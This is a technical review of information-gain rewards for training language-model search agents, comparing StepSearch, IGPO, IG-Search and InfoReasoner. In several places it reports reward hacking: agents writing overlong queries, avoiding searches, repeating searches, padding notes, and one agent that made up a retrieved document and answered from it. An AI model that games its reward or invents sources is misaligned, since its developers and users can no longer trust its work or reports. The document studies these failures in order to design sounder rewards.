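A search can reduce entropy while making the correct answer less likely. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer and 0.6 to a wrong one, then reads a misleading passage that changes these to 0.05 and 0.95. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20, so an entropy reward gives the agent 0.47, even though the log-probability of the correct answer has fallen by 2.08. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that entropy gain can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong, and they train on the probability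 of the correct answer instead.

For an agent whose probabilities are accurate, the two measures have the same average. Entropy is therefore most misleading when the agent is overconfident, and reinforcement learning can make overconfidence worse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that after GRPO training, models gave higher probabilities to both their correct and incorrect responses. A search agent trained on entropy could also learn to search for confirmation of what it already believes. If it believes that the singer is Beyoncé, a query about Beyoncé's birthplace will return passages that make it more certain that the answer is Houston.

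Measuring information gain by the correct answer's probability removes this incentive but requires a reference answer for every training question. Errors in those answers also make the reward less accurate, which could happen with a disputed fact such as the date of the first *Curious George* book.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Any reward for progress can distract an agent from its task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal earned extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

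Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and γ = 1 means no discount. Riding in a circle no longer earns extra reward, because the agent loses on the way out what it gains on the way back. For a search agent, the state is everything in its context so far, and the potential could be ln p, the log-probability of the correct answer.

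With γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential is the same for every attempt at a question, but the final one depends on what the agent did. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential added by the step before, but no later step subtracts the potential added by the last one. The designer therefore sets the potential to zero once the episode ends, so that it doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

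For the question above, submitting an answer takes the potential from ln p to 0, so it adds −ln p. These are the extra rewards for three attempts, rounded to two decimals:

| Attempt | Final probability | Gains from searching | Added on answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| One search | 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| Three searches | 0.8 | 2.08 | 0.22 | 2.30 |

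The agent's actions can't change the total, so the correctness reward alone still determines the best behaviour. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for language-model agents with a limited number of steps.

If GRPO receives only one total reward per attempt, the shaping has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every attempt and GRPO subtracts the mean. The shaping can help only if the algorithm credits each search separately. The guarantee also preserves the faults of the original reward, so under exact match a lucky guess still receives as much total reward as a researched answer.

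### Does a summed gain qualify?

A reward that simply adds the gains to the correctness score does not meet the condition at the end of the episode. It leaves out the final step in the table, so the three attempts earn 0, 1.39 and 2.08 instead of 2.30 each. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a reward with this gap. Each turn before the last earns its gain, and the last turn earns the outcome reward.

The sum therefore changes the agent's objective. At a weight of 0.5, a wrong answer after the three searches earns 0.5 × 2.08 = 1.04, slightly more than the 1 earned by a lucky guess without searching. Some developers want this change. *Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, keeps the final potential so that partial progress earns something. Its progress score never exceeds 1 and has a weight of 0.25, so a failed attempt earns at most 0.25, while a successful one earns 1.25.

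Log-probability has no such limit, because ln p falls without bound as p approaches 0. A developer could treat every probability below 0.01 as 0.01, which limits the difference in gain between two attempts at the same question to 4.6. Any weight below about 0.22 then gives every right answer a higher reward than every wrong one. Training might still favor larger gains over a slightly higher success rate. Rewarding evidence may be worth that risk because it discourages guessing, but the developer then has to test the reward instead of relying on the theorem.

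A summed gain can meet some of the other conditions. An agent's belief depends on everything it has read, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also requires a bounded potential and the same discount in shaping as in the rest of training. A developer can arrange both.

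### Clipping, standardisation and a changing policy

Clipping negative gains to zero spares the agent a penalty when a search returns poor results, but it also brings back the bicycle problem. Suppose the correct answer's probability goes from 0.4 to 0.1, back to 0.4, down to 0.1 and up to 0.4 again. The gains are −1.39, +1.39, −1.39 and +1.39, which add up to zero without clipping and 2.77 with it. The clipped reward is therefore higher than if the probability had stayed at 0.4 throughout.

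AutoSearch's quality reward avoids negative values in a safer way, by rewarding only improvements on the best intermediate answer so far. If the agent's answer gets worse, it receives no penalty, and it receives no reward for returning to its earlier best.

Standardising the gains step by step also breaks the telescoping. Suppose a program subtracts the mean gain μ of all searches in the group from each gain and divides by their standard deviation σ. For an attempt with n searches, the standardised gains add up to

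$$\frac{(\ln p_n - \ln p_0) - n\mu}{\sigma}$$

Each search changes the reward through the extra term, −nμ, which lowers the reward if the average search helps and raises it if the average search misleads the agent. A useless repeated search can therefore receive a positive reward on exactly the questions where searching does harm.

Dividing by the standard deviation σ also cancels any small weight on the gains, as it does with a small search penalty. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied this with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on simulated household tasks and online shopping. The agents predicted what they would observe next and earned a small reward whenever their prediction score improved. These rewards telescope, so they could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a household task. Yet all eleven runs that used both this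 reward and division by σ collapsed. On the household tasks, the agents ended up completing almost none, although their predictions were almost perfect.

Wang traces the collapse to groups in which every attempt failed. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to success rates of 1 per cent or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the prediction reward. This is strong evidence about the cause, although it comes from a single-author preprint that did not test question answering. A search agent's reward may also be harder to exploit, because the agent cannot see the reference answer and so cannot steer towards whatever is easy to predict.

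The last difficulty is that the potential usually comes from the model being trained, so the same passage can produce a different gain after each update. The theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma discusses a 2012 extension that allows the potential to change over time, provided each step evaluates the old state with the potential at the time the agent left it and the new state with the potential at the time the agent reached it. But he warns that the guarantee for the original task does not follow if the potential depends on the policy's own parameters.

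*CIGPO* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the gain with a frozen copy of the model, which keeps the potential fixed. However, the potential then reflects what the old model could infer from a passage, so it may undervalue evidence that the agent has since learned to use. Freezing the model is also not enough to restore the guarantee, because CIGPO gives the last turn an F1 reward without cancelling the final potential.

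## Measuring information gain during training

Using information gain as a reward requires calculating it for every search in every training attempt. The methods StepSearch, IGPO, IG-Search and InfoReasoner calculate it differently and can give the same search very different scores.

In a two-search version of the perfume example, the first search links Curious to Britney Spears, and the second finds her birthplace. The similarities and probabilities below are invented.

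### Similarity to reference documents

*StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measures progress by comparing what the agent retrieves with what it should have retrieved. The agent is trained on MuSiQue, whose questions come with the documents that support each step of the answer. The comparison uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that appear in few documents. The similarity is near 1 for two texts with the same distinctive words and 0 for two texts with no words in common.

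The program remembers the best similarity so far for each of the n reference documents. If m_i is that value for document i and c_i is the best similarity among the passages from the current search, the gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_i - m_i,\ 0)$$

The program then subtracts a redundancy penalty P, the share of passages from the current search that the agent had already retrieved. The reward for each search is G − P.

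The perfume question would have two reference documents, one about Curious and one about Spears. Suppose the passages from the first search have a similarity of 0.8 to the Curious document and 0.2 to the Spears document. The gain is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.50. The second search raises the similarity to the Spears document from 0.2 to 0.9, for a gain of (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.35. If one of its three passages had also come up in the first search, a penalty of 0.33 would reduce its reward to 0.02, even though it found the birthplace.

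A single search that returns only passages the agent has already retrieved incurs a penalty of 1, which equals the maximum total gain for an attempt. The agent can avoid this penalty without finding anything useful, because an irrelevant search that returns new passages is not penalized. TF-IDF also gives too low a score to a passage that states the right fact in different words from the reference document.

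Comparing word counts needs no extra work from the language model, so this measure probably takes the least compute of the four, although Wang, Zheng and colleagues give no timings. Preparing the data takes most of the work. The method needs reference documents, and they also had GPT-4o write sub-questions and search queries for each training question, then added a reward for queries worded like GPT-4o's.

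Agents trained with PPO and only an F1 reward averaged an exact match of 0.179 over four multi-hop test sets at 3 billion parameters and 0.322 at 7 billion. The full method raised these averages to 0.294 and 0.362. The next table shows averages over the same four sets for different versions of the step reward. Only the 7-billion-parameter agents in the table were trained with the reward for query wording.

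| Reward for each search | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | 0.324 |
| Penalty only | 0.190 | 0.340 |
| Gain only | 0.298 | 0.315 |
| Gain and penalty | 0.300 | 0.362 |

The gain accounts for almost all the improvement in the smaller model. In the larger model, using the gain alone was slightly worse than using no step reward, and the gain helped only when combined with the penalty. Each figure comes from one reported score per test set, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

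The reward for query wording caused problems when Wang, Zheng and colleagues used it as the only process reward. In one attempt, the agent had to find the birth date of the leader who wanted to unify Germany. It wrote a sensible query about Otto von Bismarck but did not close the search tag properly, so no search ran. It then made up a retrieved document and answered from that. This reward depends on the words of the query and not on the search results, so inventing the results does not reduce it.

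### The change in the answer's probability

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), need only the correct answer. After each turn, a program takes everything in the agent's context and calculates the probability that the policy would now produce that answer. If this probability is p_t after turn t, the turn earns

$$r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

IGPO combines these turn rewards with a reward for the final answer. The measure takes little compute because the model only scores the few tokens of a known answer, without generating any text.

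Suppose the probability of "McComb, Mississippi" is 0.05 before the first search, 0.20 after it and 0.80 after the second. The reward is 0.15 for the first search and 0.60 for the second.

The conference's page for *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* describes the reward as the increase in probability, as above, but *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the increase in log-probability. In the example, log-probability would give both searches 1.39, because each makes the answer four times as likely. It therefore gives much more credit to early clues than the plain difference does. It also gives 1.39 to a rise from 0.001 to 0.004, which may be noise, while the plain difference gives that rise only 0.003.

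A more basic weakness is that a turn includes reasoning as well as a search. If the agent recalls that Spears was born in McComb, writes this down and then sends a pointless query, the probability of the correct answer jumps and the whole turn gets the credit. Liang and colleagues make this criticism, and their method tries to separate the effect of the search from that of the reasoning.

An agent cannot reliably increase its measured information gain by writing down guesses. If the correct answer's probability starts at 0.2 and the agent commits fully to a guess that has a 20 per cent chance of being right, a right guess gains 0.8 and a wrong one loses 0.2, so the average gain is zero. With log-probability, the expected gain is negative because a wrong guess makes the correct answer extremely improbable.

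Wang, Dai and colleagues report higher accuracy and better use of training data than strong baselines. Liang and colleagues reproduce IGPO's scores for a 3-billion-parameter agent, which averaged 0.489 F1 on the usual seven test sets. Their own IG-Search agent averaged 0.518, but the two scores are hard to compare because the agents were trained on different data and searched different sources. IGPO searched the live web through Google, with sixteen attempts per question and up to ten turns. IG-Search used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with five attempts and up to five searches. Natural Questions alone accounts for about three fifths of the difference in average score, and IGPO did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle.

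Turn rewards also can't help much when none of the attempts gets closer to the answer, since all the gains are then near zero. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (July 2026) addresses this by using the gain during sampling. It grows the attempts as a tree, measures the gain at each unfinished branch, and uses it to decide which branches to continue. More computing time can then go to attempts that have moved closer to the answer.

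IGPO also takes its probabilities from the changing policy. *TIPS* instead bases its reward shaping on a teacher model's probabilities, much as CIGPO uses a frozen copy of the policy.

### A comparison with random documents

IG-Search tests what the retrieved passages contribute by swapping them for irrelevant ones. It builds on AutoRefine, an earlier method in which the agent writes a short note on the evidence after each search. For each search, a program makes three copies of the context up to that point and replaces the latest passages and note with those from a search for some other question. The earlier searches stay as they were. The program then compares how probable the correct answer a* is in the real context and in the three altered ones:

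$$\mathrm{IG} = \ln \pi(a^* \mid \text{real}) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\ln \pi(a^* \mid \text{random}_j)$$

Here π is the policy's probability, and each logarithm is averaged over the answer's tokens so that long answers do not produce larger gains than short ones. Liang and colleagues state that this quantity is a log-likelihood ratio, not a Shannon information gain, because it concerns only the correct answer and not the model's whole belief about the possible answers. They keep the name because a positive value still means the passages made the model more confident in the correct answer.

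In the perfume example, suppose the answer has a probability of 0.20 with the real passages from the first search and 0.04 with random ones. The gain is ln(0.20/0.04) = 1.61. If the corresponding probabilities for the second search are 0.80 and 0.20, its gain is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39.

The random passages control for length. When Liang and colleagues compared the real context with one that had no passages, average exact match was 0.403, the same as without a gain reward. Random passages gave 0.430. The search engine's lowest-ranked results for the same query gave only 0.414, probably because they were still related to the question.

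The gain affects only the words of the query. If A is the attempt's GRPO advantage and the query has n tokens, each of those tokens receives

$$A + 0.3\,\frac{\mathrm{IG}}{n}$$

If the first query has four tokens, each token gets an extra 0.3 × 1.61/4 = 0.12. This is small compared with the +2 that an attempt receives when it is the only one of five to succeed. Liang and colleagues add the extra amount after GRPO has standardised the answer reward, so dividing by the standard deviation cannot magnify it the way it did in the experiments on predicting observations.

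When every attempt fails, A is zero and the gain becomes the main learning signal. All five attempts failed on about 58 per cent of questions in the first training step and on 10 per cent by step 200. One such question was who directed the film that won Best Picture for 1994. One agent searched for the winner, found a passage that named Robert Zemeckis as the director of *Forrest Gump*, and answered with the producer's name. Its first query had a gain of 1.58, compared with 0.08 for another agent's search for "best picture movies".

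The printed examples don't show whether a first search earns credit when it finds only an intermediate fact. In the *Forrest Gump* attempt, and in another two-hop example about the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, the first passage already contains the final answer. If a first search only identifies the singer of a perfume advert, for example, it raises the probability the model assigns to her birthplace only if the model already associates her with that place. On multi-hop test questions, the average gain was 0.91 for the first search, 0.68 for the second and 0.31 for the third, so first searches did earn credit, but it isn't clear how often they did so without retrieving the answer itself.

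### How agents exploit the gain

Liang and colleagues process the gain in several ways before using it. They removed each safeguard in turn from the 3-billion-parameter agent:

| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 |
| Without the cap on extreme gains | 0.420 |
| Without the dead zone | 0.416 |
| Without division by query length | 0.408 |
| Without any gain reward | 0.403 |
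| With full negative scores | 0.391 |

A search has a negative gain if its passages help less than random ones. Liang and colleagues multiply negative gains by 0.1. When they used them at full strength, the agent learned to avoid the penalties by searching less, and its accuracy fell below that of an agent with no gain reward. They describe this agent as never searching, but their measurements show its average falling towards one search per attempt, compared with about 1.85 in the normal run. Removing negative gains altogether also did worse than multiplying them by 0.1.

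The bonus is divided by the number of tokens in the query. Without this division, every token would receive the whole bonus. A gain of 1.5 adds 0.45 per token, so a five-token query would receive 2.25 in total and a twenty-token query that found the same passages would receive 9. With the division, both receive 0.45 in total. When the bonus was not divided, the agent learned to write abnormally long queries, which made retrieval worse.

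If the model already knows the answer, the gain is a poor measure of the query's quality. One agent, asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, sent a good query and retrieved a passage with the correct year, 1889. The passage also mentioned 1887, which made the model slightly less sure, so the gain was −0.24. Liang and colleagues set any gain between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. This dead zone covered 36 per cent of searches at step 50 and 28 per cent at step 200. The rule depends only on the size of the gain, so it also removes small but real contributions on questions the model cannot answer.

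Above 3, the counted information gain grows only logarithmically, so a raw gain of 8 counts as 4.8. This stops a few searches with extreme gains from dominating an update.

An agent could in principle also exploit the reward through its notes, by adding an answer from memory to raise the score of a useless query. In two versions of the Wundt attempt printed by Liang and colleagues, the first query was the same, but the gain was 1.72 when the agent's note named Wundt's father and 1.52 when it did not. A query's score therefore depends partly on what the agent writes afterwards. Keeping the original note in the altered contexts would remove this advantage. A version that did so scored 0.428, almost the same as the normal one, so this exploit probably did little harm.

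Liang and colleagues also argue that the agent was not inflating its gains, because first searches kept a higher average gain than later ones throughout training. They say that raising every gain uniformly would have made the averages converge, but adding the same amount to each average would leave the gaps unchanged. Better evidence is that a larger share of searches retrieved the correct answer than in training without the gain reward, and that exact match improved too.

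### What IG-Search gained

The clearest test of the reward is the comparison with AutoRefine, which uses the same notes and answer rewards. The gain reward raised average exact match from 0.405 to 0.430 over three runs of each method with the 3-billion-parameter base model. The improvement was 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3 points at 14 billion. The gain reward increased training time by about 6.4 per cent, from 236 to 251 seconds per step, but did not increase the time needed to answer a question after training.

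The agent also searched more selectively. It averaged 1.3 searches on single-hop questions and 2.4 on multi-hop ones, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for AutoRefine. The reward has no explicit penalty for each search, so the reduction on single-hop questions must have been indirect, perhaps through the small penalties for unhelpful searches.

At 3 billion parameters, IG-Search averaged 0.9 points more across seven question sets than GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. Bamboogle raised GiGPO's average considerably. GiGPO scored 0.641 on it, while no other agent of that size in the comparison scored above 0.424. Bamboogle has only 125 questions but counts for a seventh of the average. On the other six sets, IG-Search averaged 0.431 and GiGPO 0.384. The same pattern appeared at 7 billion parameters, where IG-Search averaged 0.479 overall and GiGPO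 0.472.

The 3-billion-parameter base agent did better than StepSearch on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, and almost the same on MuSiQue. It did so without reference documents, but it also had more training questions and AutoRefine's notes.

### Grouping answers by meaning

IGPO and IG-Search measure the probability of particular strings. If the reference answer is "Luther Gulick", a passage that makes the model more likely to write "Luther H. Gulick" may earn too little reward. InfoReasoner, the method by Hu and colleagues, avoids this by measuring the probability of an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording.

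For each search, the policy generates twelve answers from the question alone and twelve more from the question and the retrieved passages. A smaller language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares the answers in pairs. If two answers imply each other, they belong to the same group. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and finds the group c* that matches the reference answer. The gain is

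$$r = \ln p(c^* \mid \text{question and passages}) - \ln p(c^* \mid \text{question})$$

Suppose the group containing "McComb" and "McComb, Mississippi" has a probability of 0.10 from the question alone, 0.30 with the passages about the perfume and 0.60 with those about Spears. The gains are 1.10 and 1.79. Hu and colleagues average the gains within an attempt, multiply by 0.6 and add the exact-match score, which is 1 here, so the reward is 1 + 0.6 × 1.45 = 1.87.

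A useful search can therefore earn credit in a failed attempt, but because GRPO receives only the total, a useless search in the same attempt shares that credit. A wrong answer can also earn more than a right one. Asked who plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard*, the agent retrieved passages naming Samuel L. Jackson but answered "Gary Oldman". The gain was 0.808, so the attempt earned 0.48 despite the wrong answer. Even a right answer would have earned only 0.45 if a search had misled the model as badly as in another example, where the gain was −0.915.

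Sampling causes a further problem on hard questions. If each sampled answer has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, all twelve will be wrong 54 per cent of the time. The estimated probability is then zero and its logarithm is undefined, which the printed algorithm doesn't handle. A program could substitute a small number for zero, but the choice of number would affect the reward. If the passages raise the probability to 0.5, the gain is 3.9 with a substitute of 0.01 and 6.2 with 0.001.

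Training a 3-billion-parameter agent with the gain raised average exact match on the usual seven sets from 0.299 to 0.346. That was the best of five weights:

| Weight on the gain | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exact match | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.315 | 0.346 | 0.304 | 0.320 |

Every positive weight did better than a weight of zero, which is good evidence that the reward helps. But the scores rise and fall across the weights without a pattern, so chance probably accounts for part of the 4.7-point gain at the chosen weight.

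At 7 billion parameters, InfoReasoner averaged 0.391, compared with 0.369 for AutoRefine. These scores are not comparable with those of IG-Search, because Liang and colleagues report 0.455 for AutoRefine at the same size. The trained InfoReasoner agent needed fewer searches than Search-R1. On HotpotQA, it scored 41.4 per cent with a limit of two turns, while Search-R1's best score was 34.6 per cent, with a limit of six.

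The extra sampling and comparison increased training time from 246 to 472 seconds per step, a factor of 1.9. IG-Search's measure added 15 seconds on comparable hardware, although the models' training settings differed. Grouping by meaning is therefore hard to justify for short answers with few variants, where a list of accepted strings would work about as well.

### What happens when the agent repeats a search

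The four measures differ most when a search adds nothing. The table continues the perfume example with an exact repeat of the search for Spears's birthplace, on the assumption that rereading the same passages doesn't change any probability.

| Measure | Perfume search | Birthplace search | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepSearch | 0.50 | 0.02 | −1.00 |
| IGPO, probability | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 |
| IGPO, log-probability | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
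| IG-Search | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0 |
| InfoReasoner | 1.10 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

StepSearch penalises the repeated search, while IGPO and IG-Search give it no credit. InfoReasoner scores it as highly as the original because its algorithm compares each search with the question alone, without accounting for what the agent has already read. The repeat raises the average gain from 1.45 to 1.56, so the attempt's reward rises from 1.87 to 1.94. An agent could therefore earn more by repeating its best search. Hu and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and their limit of two searches during training gives the agent little opportunity for it. Measuring each search's gain from the context after the previous search would remove the incentive.

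Averaging has the opposite effect on a search that is useful but less informative than the others. Adding a search with a gain of 0.5 to the original two would lower the average from 1.45 to 1.13, even if the agent needed it to answer correctly.

### The need for a known answer

StepSearch needs reference documents, and the other three measures need a correct answer. Developers can therefore use them only on training questions that someone has already answered. This suits short factual questions, but a request for a literature review or travel advice has no single correct answer whose probability a program could track. Liang and colleagues have not tested whether their settings work for numerical or long answers.

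The reference answer must also be correct. In the Bismarck attempt, the question asked for his date of birth, but the reference answer was 1862, the year he became prime minister of Prussia. The agent correctly answered 1 April 1815, although it had invented its source. A real passage with that date would probably have made "1862" less likely, so a measure based on the reference answer would have given the search a negative gain.

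The corpus may also lack the correct answer to a question. Searches for it should then have gains near zero, so these measures don't reward the agent for continuing to search. But they don't teach it to abstain, because they only track the probability of the reference answer. Under IGPO, an agent would even lose reward for becoming less confident in a lucky guess after finding no evidence for it.

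Later work still requires known answers. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* uses the correct answer to choose branches, and *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (October 2026) trains on questions with known answers. For questions without a known answer, Liang and colleagues suggest using the most common answer among the attempts. If most attempts made the same mistake, however, the reward would favour searches that supported the wrong answer.

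*InfoPO* trains agents to help users with vague requests, and rewards a turn if the feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next. The same method could train search agents without using the correct answer, but a misleading passage can change an agent's next action as much as a helpful one.

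## Giving credit to the search that earned it

InfoReasoner adds the average gain from an attempt's searches to the reward for the whole attempt, while IG-Search adds each gain only to the query that produced it. The two methods differ in credit assignment, the choice of which actions in an attempt receive the reward. As *ABSeeker* (2026) also points out, crediting every action equally leaves useful searches in failed attempts unrewarded and rewards mistakes in successful ones.

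### Two places to put the same score

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, compared the two options directly. Let r_i be the answer score of attempt i, and let e_{i,t} be the new evidence found by its search t, as a share of all the evidence that the question needs. The whole-trajectory version adds the evidence to the answer score:

$$R_i = r_i + 0.25\sum_t e_{i,t}$$

The evidence therefore changes the advantage of every token that the agent wrote in the attempt.

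The per-query version leaves the answer's advantage A_i unchanged and adds a second term only for the tokens of query t:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.5\,\frac{L_{i,t}}{q_{i,t}}\,z(e_{i,t})$$

Here z standardises the evidence e_{i,t} against what search t found in the other attempts at the same question. The query has q tokens, and the full tool call containing it has L tokens. If the query makes up half of the call, the two factors cancel and the query's tokens get A_i + z(e_{i,t}).

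Suppose the perfume question needs two pieces of evidence, and the agent makes five attempts. One attempt identifies Britney Spears, finds her birthplace, makes a pointless third search for the location of McComb and answers correctly. Two others identify Spears with their first search, find nothing with their second and answer wrongly. The last two find nothing in two searches and also answer wrongly. These are the advantages in the successful attempt and in one of the attempts that got halfway:

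| Tokens | Answer reward only | Evidence added to the whole reward | Evidence added to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempt, first search | +2.00 | +1.99 | +2.82 |
| Right attempt, second search | +2.00 | +1.99 | +4.00 |
| Right attempt, pointless third search | +2.00 | +1.99 | +2.00 |
| Right attempt, answer | +2.00 | +1.99 | +2.00 |
| Wrong attempt, useful first search | −0.50 | −0.37 | +0.32 |
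| Wrong attempt, useless second search | −0.50 | −0.37 | −1.00 |
| Wrong attempt, answer | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.50 |

Adding the evidence to the whole reward changes little here, because the answer score accounts for most of the difference between attempts. With per-query credit, the update encourages the useful search in the failed attempt while still discouraging its wrong answer. The pointless third search keeps its +2 because no other attempt made a third search to compare it with, so per-query credit doesn't necessarily discourage needless searches.

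Both versions provide a learning signal when every answer in a group earns the same score but the attempts found different amounts of evidence. In that case, the 0.25 weight cancels out in the whole-trajectory version, as a small search penalty does.

### Evidence for crediting the query

To measure evidence, Huang and colleagues built 14,000 training questions from Wikidata, a database of facts, and recorded the sub-questions and Wikipedia passages behind each one. For one question, the agent had to find the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174. Its first search returned a passage identifying the monarch as Naratheinkha and another placing King Narathu in the Pagan dynasty, but not the annotated passage showing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Plain evidence coverage counts two of the three facts as found. A stricter version counts only one, because it gives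 no credit for the dynasty until the agent finds the family link. A third measure needs no annotations and checks only whether a passage contains the final answer.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with F1 as the answer reward and five attempts per question. With the answer reward alone, the model averaged an F1 of 51.25 over 3,197 questions from the usual seven test sets. The next table shows the averages with each measure added.

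| Measure | Added to the whole reward | Added to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer found in a passage | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Every version did better than the answer reward alone, and for each measure the per-query version did better than the other version. However, the two versions may also differ in how strongly they change the policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the credit is placed.

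Huang and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they shuffled the per-query credit among attempts at the same question, so that a query could receive the credit earned by another attempt's query. Average F1 fell from 54.34 to 52.22 with evidence coverage, and from 53.51 to 50.39 with the answer check. Shuffling did not change the total credit, so these losses came from giving it to the wrong searches. F1 fell much more on multi-hop questions, where an attempt is more likely to mix useful and useless searches.

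They also tested how much of the benefit came from groups of attempts with tied answer scores, where the answer reward gives no learning signal. F1 was 52.07 when only those groups received credit for evidence coverage, and 54.02, close to the full result, when only the other groups did. Credit for searches helped more where the answer reward already gave a learning signal. One reason may be that attempts with tied scores often retrieved equally useful evidence. In a sample of 332 tied groups from earlier training runs, the stricter coverage measure differed between attempts in only 63.

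The new agent found more evidence but did not clearly use it better. On 1,200 synthetic questions kept out of training, average coverage rose from 27.5 to 32.0 per cent, while the average number of searches rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. At a given level of coverage, the new agent's answers were about as accurate as those of the agent trained on answers alone.

Coverage can also reward evidence that the agent doesn't need. When asked where a film historian had taught since 1966, the new agent found a passage naming both Robert Rosenstone and the California Institute of Technology. It already had the answer, but it then searched for Rosenstone's career there and retrieved a second annotated passage, which raised coverage from 50 to 100 per cent. During training, such a search could earn extra credit.

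Jin and colleagues had earlier found that a bonus for retrieving the answer usually reduced accuracy, but Huang and colleagues' similar answer check helped even when they added it to the whole reward. Jin and colleagues gave their bonus only after a wrong answer, which narrowed the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, whereas Huang and colleagues gave theirs in both cases. The models and training questions also differed, so this difference in the bonus may not be the only reason for the different results.

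### Comparing searches made from the same position

GiGPO and Tree-GRPO assign credit to individual steps without measuring evidence. Both compare what different attempts achieved from the same position.

GiGPO uses text similarity to find matching states across attempts. If the agent has learned in two attempts that the singer is Britney Spears, GiGPO compares its next steps in those attempts by the rewards that followed. Each step's advantage is the attempt's usual advantage plus a weighted advantage from this comparison. The comparison adds nothing for a step if no other attempt reached a similar state.

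Tree-GRPO creates matching positions by returning to a point partway through an attempt and generating new continuations from there. The branches share everything before that point, so any difference in their rewards comes from what followed. Tree-GRPO standardises each branch's answer reward twice, once against the other branches of the same tree and once against all the attempts at the question, and adds the results. A single lucky or unlucky continuation can still cause either method to give the step before it too much or too little credit.

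### Four methods in one codebase

Zhao and colleagues reimplemented Search-R1's answer reward, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO in one codebase to compare them under the same conditions. They used 9,000 multi-hop training questions, eight attempts per question, and the Wikipedia corpus with the missing documents they had added. They tested the methods on 4,125 questions from five sets, sampling four answers to each question.

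The next table gives average exact match. "Hermes" is a tool-call format that matches the Qwen instruct models' earlier training, and "tags" is the Search-R1 format.

| Model and format | Answer reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
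| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

The plain answer reward was best in three of the five settings. IGPO's scores varied most, from 29.70 to 49.12. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lowest score to the base model, which is weak at following instructions and learning from context. This would make the model's probabilities for the correct answer unreliable.

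That score may also reflect a collapse in searching, because the agent averaged 1.00 search per question. It had the highest score of the four on PopQA, where one search is usually enough, and by far the lowest on the multi-hop sets. Unreliable probabilities could have caused this collapse, but the experiment does not show whether they did.

The ranking also depends on details unrelated to credit. When Zhao and colleagues increased the training batch from 32 to 64 questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with tags, the answer reward rose from third place to first, at 44.93, and Tree-GRPO fell from first to last, at 38.25. When they removed the questions that the original corpus could not answer and retrained Qwen3-8B, IGPO was the best of the four on both versions of the corpus. The study is therefore good evidence that none of these methods reliably beats the answer reward, though it does little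 to show that the answer reward is better.

### How the methods changed searching

To examine the searches, Zhao and colleagues ran the four Hermes-format Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 new questions with annotated evidence. At each step, they also gave the untrained model the search history and asked it for the next query. In the next table, recall is the share of the supporting documents that a search found, and overlap is the share of its results that the agent had already retrieved.

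| Measure | Answer reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search turns per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained agent | 37.23% | 49.58% | 43.09% | 39.76% |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.73% | 40.00% | 43.62% | 42.55% |
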